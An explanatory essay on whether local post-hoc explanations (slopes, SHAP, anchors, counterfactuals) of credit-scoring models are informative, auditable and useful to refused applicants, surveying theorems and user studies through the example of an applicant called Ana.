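Scrambling a model's weights can reveal that an explanation has nothing to do with the model. But even a true explanation that passes this test can tell Ana very little. Suppose the lender tells her that, at her income, her score rises by 0.6 points per thousand euros. She will probably conclude that a 5,000-euro raise would add about 3 points, and that people who earn slightly more than she does score slightly higher. The lender told her neither, so both are guesses about how the model treats data other than her own. Whether she can rely on them depends on what else she knows about the model.

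### Which models can Ana rule out?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, Eric Günther, Balázs Szabados and colleagues give this problem a mathematical form. Let F be the set of all decision functions that the lender might be using, as far as Ana knows. Her score of 38 rules out every function that would have given her a different score. An explanation also rules out every function that would have come with a different explanation. If x₀ is Ana's data, f is the lender's real function and E(g, x₀) is the explanation she would get if the lender used g, two sets remain:

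- F_predict: all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)
- F_explain: all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

Now draw a random sample S of other applicants and list every combination of scores that the functions in F_predict could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the functions in F_explain cannot produce all of these combinations:

Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

Here |S means that we look only at the scores of people in the sample, and ⊊ means that the set on the left is strictly smaller. An uninformative explanation rules out none of the patterns of other people's scores that were possible when Ana knew only her own score.

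Suppose Ana knows that the lender's formula has the form a + b·I + c·M. Her score and the two slopes, 0.6 and −11, then leave only one possibility, 42 + 0.6·I − 11·M, and she can calculate everybody's score. If she knows instead that the formula may also multiply income by missed payments, as the real one does, these possibilities remain:

38 + 0.6·(I − 30) − 11·(M − 2) + d·(I − 30)·(M − 2)

She can still work out the score of anyone who shares her income or her number of missed payments, because the last term is then zero. She can't work out Clara's score, but if Clara told her it was 80, Ana could calculate that d is −0.2 and would have the lender's whole formula. The explanation is very informative in both cases because Ana already knew so much about the form of the rule.

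An explanation can rule out a few functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree gives everyone in the same region the same score, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If Ana learns that the slope at her data is zero, she can rule out trees that have a cut exactly there. But moving the cut a tiny distance away could leave every score in the sample unchanged, so she has learned nothing useful.

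### A wiggle one euro wide

Suppose Ana knows only that the lender's function is smooth, meaning it has a slope everywhere. Günther and colleagues prove that the slopes at her data are then uninformative.

To see why, take a smooth function g that gives Ana 38 points but takes away 5 points for each extra 1,000 euros of income. It seems to contradict the explanation, which gave a slope of +0.6. We can remove the contradiction by adding a small wiggle to g at incomes within a distance r of Ana's:

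w(I) = 5.6·(I − 30)·(1 − ((I − 30)/r)²)²

Everywhere else, w is zero. It is also zero at exactly 30,000 euros, so Ana's score stays at 38. But its slope there is 5.6, which turns the −5 into +0.6. If r is one euro, the wiggle changes nobody's score by more than 0.002 points. If someone in the sample earns within a euro of Ana's income, we can narrow the wiggle so that no score in the sample changes.

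The lender could therefore truthfully report a slope of +0.6 even though a raise of 1,000 euros would lower Ana's score by about 5 points. The same construction works for any other function that gives her 38 points, so the explanation doesn't rule out any pattern of scores. The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, as income does.

The slopes become informative if there is a limit on how fast they can change. For example, if Ana knew that the slope for income changes by at most 0.1 for each 1,000 euros, she could be sure that a raise of 5,000 euros would add between 1.75 and 4.25 points. A limit on how steep the function can be doesn't help, because its wiggles can still be as narrow as we like.

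### The same result for other methods

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model could be |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | any smooth function | any function whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP values (marginal removal) | a decision tree of any depth | a tree up to a known depth |
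| Anchor that allows exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree up to a known depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | a tree of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree up to a known depth |
| Closest counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

A tree's depth limits how many regions it can divide applicants into. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ regions, while a tree of unlimited depth can put each person in the sample in their own tiny region.

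The result for SHAP also applies to models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, for which SHAP seems ideal. Felix gets 18 points for income and the average applicant gets 25, so his SHAP value for income is exactly −7. But if the points table could have any number of brackets, his 18 points might apply only to people who earn the same as he does to the cent. He then couldn't infer anything from the −7 about how many points he would get with a slightly higher income.

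SHAP can be uninformative even for simple models if real applicants never have certain combinations of features, because its attributions then depend partly on how the model scores made-up applicants with those combinations.

Anchors without exceptions are different because they cover a whole group. If everyone with at least two missed payments and an income below 50,000 euros is refused, Ana knows the decision for all of them. An anchor with 95% precision doesn't guarantee this, because any given group of people in the sample could be among the exceptions.

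An ordinary counterfactual gives the decision for only one other set of data. The closest counterfactual reveals much more, because everyone whose data is closer to Ana's must get the same decision as she did. Suppose a difference of one missed payment counts as much as a difference of 20,000 euros in income, and the closest approval is at 50,000 euros with two missed payments. Then everyone with two missed payments who earns more than 10,000 but less than 50,000 euros is refused. But Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

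A lender can make an ordinary counterfactual informative by adding the score it would lead to and a limit on how fast scores can change. With no missed payments, Ana would have scored 60. If the lender also told her that a 1,000 euro difference in income never changes the score by more than 1 point for people with a clean record, she would know that everyone with a clean record and an income between 20,000 and 40,000 euros scores at least 50 and so gets the loan.

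Günther and colleagues prove that, for the unrestricted models in the table, explanations stay uninformative even if people pool them from any finite number of applicants, because the model can always behave differently on cases that fall between the collected ones. For anchors, they prove this only if the rules don't overlap.

### What the theorems leave open for real models

Developers usually train models with some regularisation, which penalizes needless complexity, so a lender's model is not a random pick from all smooth functions and is unlikely to have a wiggle exactly at Ana's income. The theorems establish what she can rule out with certainty, but not how often her guesses about a typical credit model would be wrong. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic conclusions to future research, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints when people explore data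 or look for errors in code.

Every real model has some limit on its complexity, but the limit may be far too high to help. For example, a credit model that adds up 400 trees of depth 6 can be written as a single tree with a depth of at most 2,400, so the theorem about trees of limited depth applies even if this limit is all Ana knows about the model. But the proof uses a sample with about as many people as the tree can have regions, a number with more than 700 digits. The explanation is therefore informative by the definition, but Ana couldn't use it.

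Informativeness is therefore a minimum requirement, as Günther and colleagues say. They recommend that organisations also report how complex or stable the model is. For Ana, a guarantee like the one about 1,000 euros and 1 point would be more useful than attributions given to a third decimal place.

### Up or down?

A person who wants a better score needs to know at least whether a feature should go up or down. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many attributions cannot reliably answer even this question. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

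- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model adds up separate contributions from the features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the person.

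When income is the model's only feature, its attribution for Ana is her score minus the average score. If we raise the scores of people whose incomes are far from hers, the average rises and her attribution falls, although the model hasn't changed near her. By choosing those people's scores, we can combine any attribution with any behaviour near Ana. For example, the attribution can be positive even if her score would fall as her income rose, or zero even if her score reacts strongly to income.

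Suppose Ana has a rule for deciding, from an attribution alone, whether a higher value would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that her chance of being right on the model where her rule does worst among those where a higher value helps, plus her chance on the model where it does worst among those where a higher value hurts, is at most 100%, a total she could also get by flipping a coin. The result requires a class of models that includes functions made of several straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can produce. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer.

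This is again a statement about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. They used five datasets in table form, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output really changed. This gave them two questions with known answers:

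- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Does the output react to this feature more than it does in 80% of other cases?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all experiments. On tabular data, plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because both questions are about small changes near the person. On images, every method was close to guessing. These experiments are better evidence about everyday models than the theorem is, although the networks were small and none was a lender's real model.

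*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions that treat such features as a group. This fits the earlier example of overlapping records of missed payments.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model to find out, as the tester did by setting Ana's missed payments to zero. Broader questions take more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 are enough to check whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The check never raises a false alarm and catches over 90% of the models that do react, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. A computer can easily do that many runs, but the tester needs access to the model.

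### No method is best in every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and plain slopes, all work by fitting a linear model to the black box. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error of the fit.

A line that fits well in one neighbourhood may fit badly in another. The line fitted around Ana is 8 points too low for Clara. The global surrogate is closer for Clara but 2 points off for Ana.

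Han and colleagues prove a general version of this. If D is the largest error of the simple model that comes closest to the black box overall, then any explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least D in some other neighbourhood. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile unless we first say which neighbourhood we care about. For example, Ana might care about incomes up to 5,000 euros above her own, while a regulator might care about all refused applicants.

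They also propose a minimum standard for choosing a method. If the black box is simple enough to serve as an explanation, the method should return the black box. If a lender's formula were 42 + 0.6·I − 11·M, a method that returned 0.6 and −11 would pass. This is a sensible check, but it applies only when the lender could simply have given the applicant the formula. For a complex model, the standard doesn't determine how large the neighbourhood should be.

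### How often do methods disagree?

We should expect methods that use different neighbourhoods to give different explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) investigates how often this happens and what people do about it.

They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists were bothered when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, where the first counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and the second counted it against. The data scientists didn't expect the numbers themselves to match, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure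 different things.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features are, in order, income, missed payments and age, and another's are missed payments, income and postcode. Two of the three features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither is in the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is zero. Other measures check whether the signs match or compare the order of all features.

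They applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. The results varied a lot:

- One dataset covered 4,937 American defendants, with seven features each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
- Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which have 20 features. On both datasets, it was as strong or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression.
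- For a model that sorted news articles by topic, using words as features, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- For an image model, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed about which patches of a picture mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

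In a final study, 25 researchers and data scientists who work with such methods compared pairs of explanations for the neural network's predictions about defendants. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When Krishna and colleagues asked which one they would rely on, in 86% of the answers they either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. A refused applicant usually sees only one explanation and doesn't know that another method would have given a different one.

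Two explanations can disagree and both be true, because they may compare the applicant with different people. Ana's missed payments matter most compared with Clara, and her income matters most compared with David. Explanations can also agree because of how the model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more about them, and the developer controls how much. If a lender used such a model, two matching explanations would be weak evidence that either was a good guide to the model's decisions.

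### Choosing among true explanations

Suppose again that the two missed payments in Ana's file belong to another customer. The lender can keep her from finding the error by comparing her with David instead of Clara. It can then truthfully tell her that income counted most, and she may never ask about the payment records.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this is the normal situation when someone wants to challenge a decision. In cooperative situations, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, everyone benefits from the most helpful explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan would rather not give the applicant grounds to contest the refusal. It can influence the explanation by choosing the method, the method's settings, the people used as the baseline, and even the model.

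Bordt and colleagues tested how much explanations can vary with these choices. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with an ordinary black-box model. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical person with a boosted-tree model, fewer than half also changed the decision of a logistic regression that had originally agreed with that model about the person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both.

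Bordt and colleagues trained two models of the same type on breast cancer data. One was trained with the correct labels and reached 96% accuracy, and the other was trained with random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so someone who saw only an explanation of the second model might not notice that the model was worthless.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and that an outsider therefore has no basis for rejecting one plausible explanation in favour of another. The first claim seems right, at least for attributions. But a regulator could limit the lender's choice of explanation without finding the one correct explanation. It could prescribe a method, its settings and a baseline in advance, just as a tax authority prescribes one way to value a house although others would be reasonable. The lender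 would still choose the model and the training data, so this would only reduce the problem.

*Explanation Hacking* (2024) raises a similar concern about explanations that give people recourse. The name recalls p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want. A lender could search through a hundred true counterfactuals for the one that suits it best. The paper argues that explanations should aim at understanding instead of advice. That might reduce the problem of selective advice, but someone who helps Ana understand the decision still has to choose which facts to tell her.

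Lenders can also go further than selecting, because researchers have shown that explanations can be made to look harmless when the model is not.

### Who could check the explanations?

An examiner who can run the lender's model can check a counterfactual with a single run. Checking an anchor requires running the model on a sample of cases that meet the anchor's conditions. To check a Shapley value, the examiner also needs to know the baseline and the method used to remove features.

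Bordt and colleagues think the examiner shouldn't bother checking explanations. Anyone who can run the model can test it directly for discrimination or other faults, using cases they choose themselves, while the lender has no reason to pick explanations that reveal the model's faults. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could confirm that the lender had computed an explanation properly, but not that it was the right one to give. This is a strong argument about finding faults in the model, but checking explanations can still be useful because applicants who can't run the model may act on what the lender tells them, and false advice can harm them even if the model is fair.

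If nobody outside the company can run the model, refused and accepted applicants could pool their data, decisions and explanations, perhaps with the help of a consumer group. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases the applicants would need.

They describe an explanation as a region around the person together with a simple model that is supposed to match the black box there. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who meets the conditions, and the simple model gives them all the same decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg then define three quantities:

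- The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the simple model gives the wrong decision.
- The explainability loss is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a limit that the auditor chooses.
- The locality, λ, is the share of all applicants who fall into the smallest of the regions.

The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss from a random sample of cases, but can judge Ana's explanation only if the sample includes other people in her region. If the region contains 15% of applicants, as in the earlier example of an anchor, a sample of 1,000 will include about 150 people from it. If it contains one applicant in 100,000, the sample will probably include no one from it except Ana, and her explanation could be made up without anyone noticing.

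Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few cases, any auditing method's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. They also describe a method whose required number of cases grows at about the same rate, so the size of the regions determines how hard auditing is.

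In data with many features, the regions can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. A linear explanation for someone on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region, or its region contains at most 3^(1−d) of all people, where d is the number of features. That limit is one person in three with two features, and about one in 1.2 billion with 20 features, as in the German credit data. Real credit data don't lie on nested spheres, so this isn't an estimate for lenders, but it shows how quickly a reasonably accurate linear explanation can become impossible to check as features are added.

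Anchors can apply to much larger regions, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable for tabular data with few features. Their results don't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation doesn't specify a region or a simple model that must be correct within it. This makes a SHAP explanation harder to check, since nobody can say which other decisions would contradict it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that auditors need more access to the model. Their theorem concerns an accurate estimate for all explanations together, but a group can sometimes disprove a single explanation without one. If the lender says that it refuses everyone with two or more missed payments and an income below 50,000 euros, one person who meets both conditions and got the loan disproves this. This only works if the lender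 commits to a rule without exceptions. If it claims 95% precision, one exception doesn't disprove the claim, and the group has to find enough similar people to estimate how common exceptions are.

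## Do people understand a decision better after such an explanation?

Suppose the lender tells Ana that she would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. Researchers could ask her whether she feels she understands the refusal, whether she trusts the lender's system, or whether she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two. Only the last question tests her understanding, because it has a right answer. The answer is no, because she would still have been a point short.

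Experiments on refusals have mostly asked people how they felt. Most of the tests with right answers come from other tasks.

### How people rate the information

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, told 397 paid online participants about a person whose home loan application was unsuccessful. They trained a random forest on public loan data and randomly gave each participant one of four levels of information about the decision, each including everything in the level before it.

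| What participants saw | Felt informed (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) | Said something was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Plus the factors and the applicant's data | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Plus a ranking of the factors | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Plus three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

The first two ratings average people's agreement with a series of statements. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) used the same kind of questionnaire, with statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made" and "I think I can trust the automated decision system". The last column probably understates the complaints, because the researchers counted people who left the question blank as satisfied.

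The list of factors alone made no significant difference to how well informed people felt or to their trust. Adding the counterfactuals made them feel better informed but hardly raised their trust.

Nobody checked whether the participants could say why this applicant had failed. The ranking could easily have misled them because it described the model as a whole. It put credit history at the top, but an applicant with a perfect credit history would have received the same ranking.

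More information can also give people reasons to distrust a system. Among participants who felt equally well informed, those who received more information trusted the system slightly less. One participant saw gender on the list of factors, thought this unfair, and wanted to know how much it counted. The ranking put gender last, but it didn't show how much any factor affected the outcome.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) described a refused loan applicant called Kim to 267 participants, only some of whom read an explanation. Whether they read one accounted for 22% of the variation in how they rated the information, leaving aside the variation due to other parts of the experiment. The figure was 29% for the statement that the information was thorough, but only 7% for the statement that it would make Kim understand the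 decision. People who knew little about AI seemed to benefit most.

Participants who also read that Kim could appeal gave the procedure better ratings. Ratings of the procedure were a much stronger predictor of whether people found the decision fair overall than ratings of the information were. A lender that wants its refusals to seem fair may therefore achieve more with an appeals process than with a longer explanation. Having a bank employee oversee the computer had no detectable effect.

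### A reason with no content

Even an explanation that contains no information can make a refusal letter seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. Their 4,250 participants in Germany read about authorities rejecting an asylum seeker's request for a transfer to another city, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application to a master's programme. Some letters came from an official and others from a fully automated system. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a bare refusal.

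| What the letter added | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| The decision follows the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria and a counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria and the cause of this refusal | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The first reason gives the person no information, since authorities always have to follow the regulations. It still produced about a quarter of the largest increase when a computer made the decision, and almost half when an official did. When an official decided on university admissions, people rated this reason about as highly as the individual ones.

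People rated decisions higher overall when they got an individual reason, especially if the decision was automated. They rated the computer's decision 0.58 points lower than the official's when the refusal came without a reason, but only about 0.2 points lower when it came with an individual one. An authority could therefore make automated decisions more acceptable by writing better letters, without improving the decisions themselves.

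Counterfactual and causal explanations did about equally well on average, but not in every case. The mother's counterfactual letter said that she could have received an offer if she had considered daycare centres further away. The causal letter said that the centres she had chosen had no places left. People rated the causal letter as fairer, perhaps because the counterfactual one sounded like a reproach.

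Henning and Langenbach also asked how understandable each decision was. The answers were so closely related to the fairness ratings that the researchers analysed only fairness. This makes it hard to know whether people who call a decision understandable have learned something about it or just view it more favourably.

### Do people prefer one kind of explanation?

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four kinds of explanation for invented decisions, such as refused loans and promotions. The first listed how much each input counted, the second gave counterfactuals, the third gave statistics about people of the same age, gender or income, and the fourth described a similar customer. For example, Sarah, a driver who hadn't qualified for the cheapest insurance, read about Claire, who had a similar record and then had an accident.

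In an online experiment with 325 people in the UK, each participant saw either one kind of explanation throughout or no explanation. With few exceptions, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to whether people found the decisions fair, deserved or understandable.

In a second experiment, 65 people saw four companies refuse the same person, each giving a different kind of explanation. This time the differences were clear, and the explanation that compared the person with a similar customer came out worst. In an earlier lab study with 19 people, one participant had objected that one employee's poor performance didn't mean another would also do badly. Refused applicants usually see a single explanation, so the experiment with 325 people is probably the better guide to how they would react. The experiment with 65 people is closer to the situation of someone who applies to several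 lenders.

Some people in the lab study found a refusal easier to accept when a counterfactual offered a realistic alternative, such as asking for a smaller loan. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises other studies in which people generally found counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important features, especially after bad news. But a counterfactual that didn't suit the person's needs could be worse than a list.

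People may find an explanation useful and still feel that they don't understand it well. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants made loan decisions with help from an AI. Those who received counterfactuals reported understanding their explanations less well than those who received feature-based explanations.

Software usually looks for counterfactuals that change the input as little as possible. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) starts from the view that measuring the size of the change doesn't fully capture what people prefer, and analyses how 206 people rated counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and for qualities such as feasibility, completeness and fairness. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*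 (2025), interviewers offered people two ways to get a loan, such as earning $500 more or borrowing $1,000 less. If someone chose the higher income, the interviewers kept raising the amount of extra income required until the person switched to the smaller loan. A lender could use such answers to estimate how hard different changes are for people, instead of relying on a distance formula.

### Noticing an unfair prediction

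*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a test with right answers. The researchers asked 160 American crowdworkers to judge predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. For eight of the 24 defendants the researchers picked, changing only the person's race would have changed the original model's prediction. They wanted to know which explanations would help people notice this.

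Two of the four kinds of explanation were global and described the model's weights or its training data. The other two were local and gave counterfactuals or similar cases. Participants generally rated predictions that depended on race as less fair, and the difference was larger with local explanations. The evidence was strongest for counterfactuals, which stated outright that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

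The counterfactuals lowered the ratings only among participants who thought it unfair to use race at all. About a third considered using race fair or were neutral. The same explanation can therefore alert one reader to discrimination and leave another unconcerned, even if both understand it.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations on people who make decisions rather than the people affected by them. Its 48 participants made parole decisions on their own, with an AI's help, and with added explanations of the AI's bias. The paper reports that the explanations led to fairer decisions. But the researchers simulated the explanations with a random number generator, so the result shows how people react to such information, not whether they can understand a real model.

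### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people's understanding by asking them to predict the outputs of two kinds of model. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One kind of model predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other classified film reviews as positive or negative.

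In one test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other test, they saw a case and the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. This second kind of prediction is close to what Ana needs when she wonders whether a change would get her the loan.

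Earlier experiments often asked people to predict the model's output on the same cases that had been explained to them, which could give away the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this, and they chose cases so that someone who knew the true answers but nothing about the model would predict its output correctly only half the time.

The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of correct predictions, with statistically significant results in bold. The ratings are the students' answers to whether the explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did".

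| Explanation | Income data, both tests | Altered cases, both kinds of data | Average rating, income data (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +5.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +5.7 | 5.0 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | +5.3 | +2.5 | 4.6 |
| Comparison with a typical case | +1.7 | **+9.5** | 4.2 |
| All four together | +0.3 | +7.4 | 5.1 |

LIME clearly improved students' predictions on the income data, which were right about 71% of the time without explanations. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, which was not significant. All four explanations together received the second-highest rating on the income data but barely improved students' predictions there.

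In Hase and Bansal's experiment, comparisons with a typical case received the lowest rating on the income data, yet they were the only explanations that significantly helped people predict the effect of a change. Participants in Binns and colleagues' experiment also disliked comparisons with another person. People may therefore sometimes learn the most from the explanation they like least. However, Hase and Bansal's comparisons came from a model that decides by comparing cases, while Binns and colleagues made theirs up.

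Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly were better at predicting the model's output. On the income data, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points, so there may be a weak relationship. Even so, a lender couldn't use satisfaction surveys to find out whether its letters help applicants understand its decisions.

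The experiment was small, with about four student tests on average per combination of method and data. The researchers also made 20 comparisons, partly based on the same answers. Chance alone would make about one of these look significant, and two did. We therefore can't be very confident that LIME helps, or rule out that the other methods do. The students also had training that most refused applicants lack.

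### More trust without better predictions

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, measured understanding and trust in an experiment on house prices. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive no explanation, a list of how much each feature mattered, an ordinary counterfactual, or a counterfactual with ranges. For Ana, a counterfactual with ranges might be that, with two missed payments, any income between 50,000 and 70,000 euros would have got her the loan.

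The participants had three tasks:

- With the AI's prediction and the explanation in front of them, they estimated the true price of a house. Only the group that received ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations.
- With neither in front of them, they estimated what the AI would predict. No group did significantly better than any other.
- They chose between their own estimate and the AI's. The group that received ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations.

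Röber and colleagues treat the first result as evidence of better understanding. But people could also have improved their estimates by staying closer to the AI's prediction, since the AI was generally more accurate than they were. The second task is a better test of whether people had learned how the model worked, and the explanations made no detectable difference on it.

The ranges therefore raised trust without helping people predict the model. This trust was useful here because the AI was good at the task. The same explanations would do harm if they made people rely more on a bad model. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, because people in every group then relied on the AI most of the time. The ranges did better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other kinds of explanation.

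### Invented refusals and real ones

Participants in the experiments on refusals usually judged a decision about a fictional person, and none of them lost a real loan, job or daycare place. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) asks people to consider decisions about their own circumstances, but it also relies on written scenarios. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no consequences and couldn't appeal or ask for a human review. Someone who has really been refused a loan may read the letter more carefully or be less willing to believe it.

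The participants also differ from the people lenders refuse. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, the average age was under 26, and almost half were students. Only a quarter of the 325 people in Binns and colleagues' online experiment had ever applied for a loan. Henning and Langenbach's participants matched the German population in age, gender and education, which makes their results more convincing, though the decisions were fictional too. The last two teams also wrote their explanations by hand, so these may have been clearer and more consistent than those software produces.

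Many methods have never been tested with people. According to a figure that Röber and colleagues cite, only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactuals include any evaluation by users.

None of these experiments followed refused applicants to their next application, so they can't show whether explanations help people get a better result. A lender could test this by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive different kinds of explanation. It could ask each applicant a question with a right answer, such as whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval, and record who gets a loan next time.

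Interviews can reveal needs that a rating scale misses. In a separate study, Yurrita and other researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and whose knowledge of AI varied widely. Besides a text to read on their own, they wanted help making sense of a decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible.

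## Do these explanations help a person contest a decision?

Suppose the lender tells Ana that an income of 50,000 euros would have got her the loan. If she accepts the refusal, she can use this to plan her next application, which is called recourse. If she thinks the lender made a mistake, she wants the refusal reversed, and she shouldn't have to earn more first.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that counterfactuals mostly help with recourse. They object that focusing on recourse takes the decision as given and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the people who designed the system to the person it affects. Contesting a decision can correct errors, but it may also matter when the outcome stays the same. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) discuss theories of justice that value contesting a decision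 as a way of respecting the person.

### When an explanation looks wrong

People may be able to spot a mistake once they know what a model relies on. Selbst and Barocas describe a model, trained on hospital records, that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Anyone who knows a little about the two diseases can see that something is wrong. The patients with asthma had done better, but only because they came to hospital earlier and got faster, more focused treatment. Similarly, LIME showed that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the picture.

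A refused applicant could use an explanation in the same way. Under the formula Ana's lender uses, someone with six missed payments loses points for earning more. An applicant who learned this could reasonably ask the lender to justify it.

Selbst and Barocas, however, doubt that intuition helps much. If the hospital's model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, doctors would have found this strange, but they couldn't have told whether it was a fluke or a discovery. Organisations use machine learning partly because it finds patterns that people wouldn't think of, so a strange pattern isn't necessarily an error. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model and why they made those choices.

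The explanation also has to be accurate. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that an inaccurate one can lead people to challenge factors that barely affected the decision.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Even when the explanation is accurate and the person's intuition is right, a conflict between the two shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to the person's. That isn't a good enough reason to reverse the decision about that person.

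They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. Suppose a lender wants customers who will repay, and it is willing to approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Its decisions can then be correct in two ways:

- A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact the lender cares about, which is whether this person would repay.
- A decision is epistemically correct if it matches the true chance of repayment among people with the same data, provided that the data are right.

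If 70% of people with Ana's data repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, because 70% is below the lender's limit. The refusal is still normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. In practice the lender has only its model's estimate and the data in its file, and an error in either can make its decision epistemically incorrect.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate their objection with the German credit data. Their model refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This seems absurd, since asking for 38 more shouldn't help. But consider what follows if we rely on the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision:

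1. The model refuses this applicant and would approve an almost identical one.
2. Both should get the same decision.
3. Therefore at least one of the two decisions is wrong.

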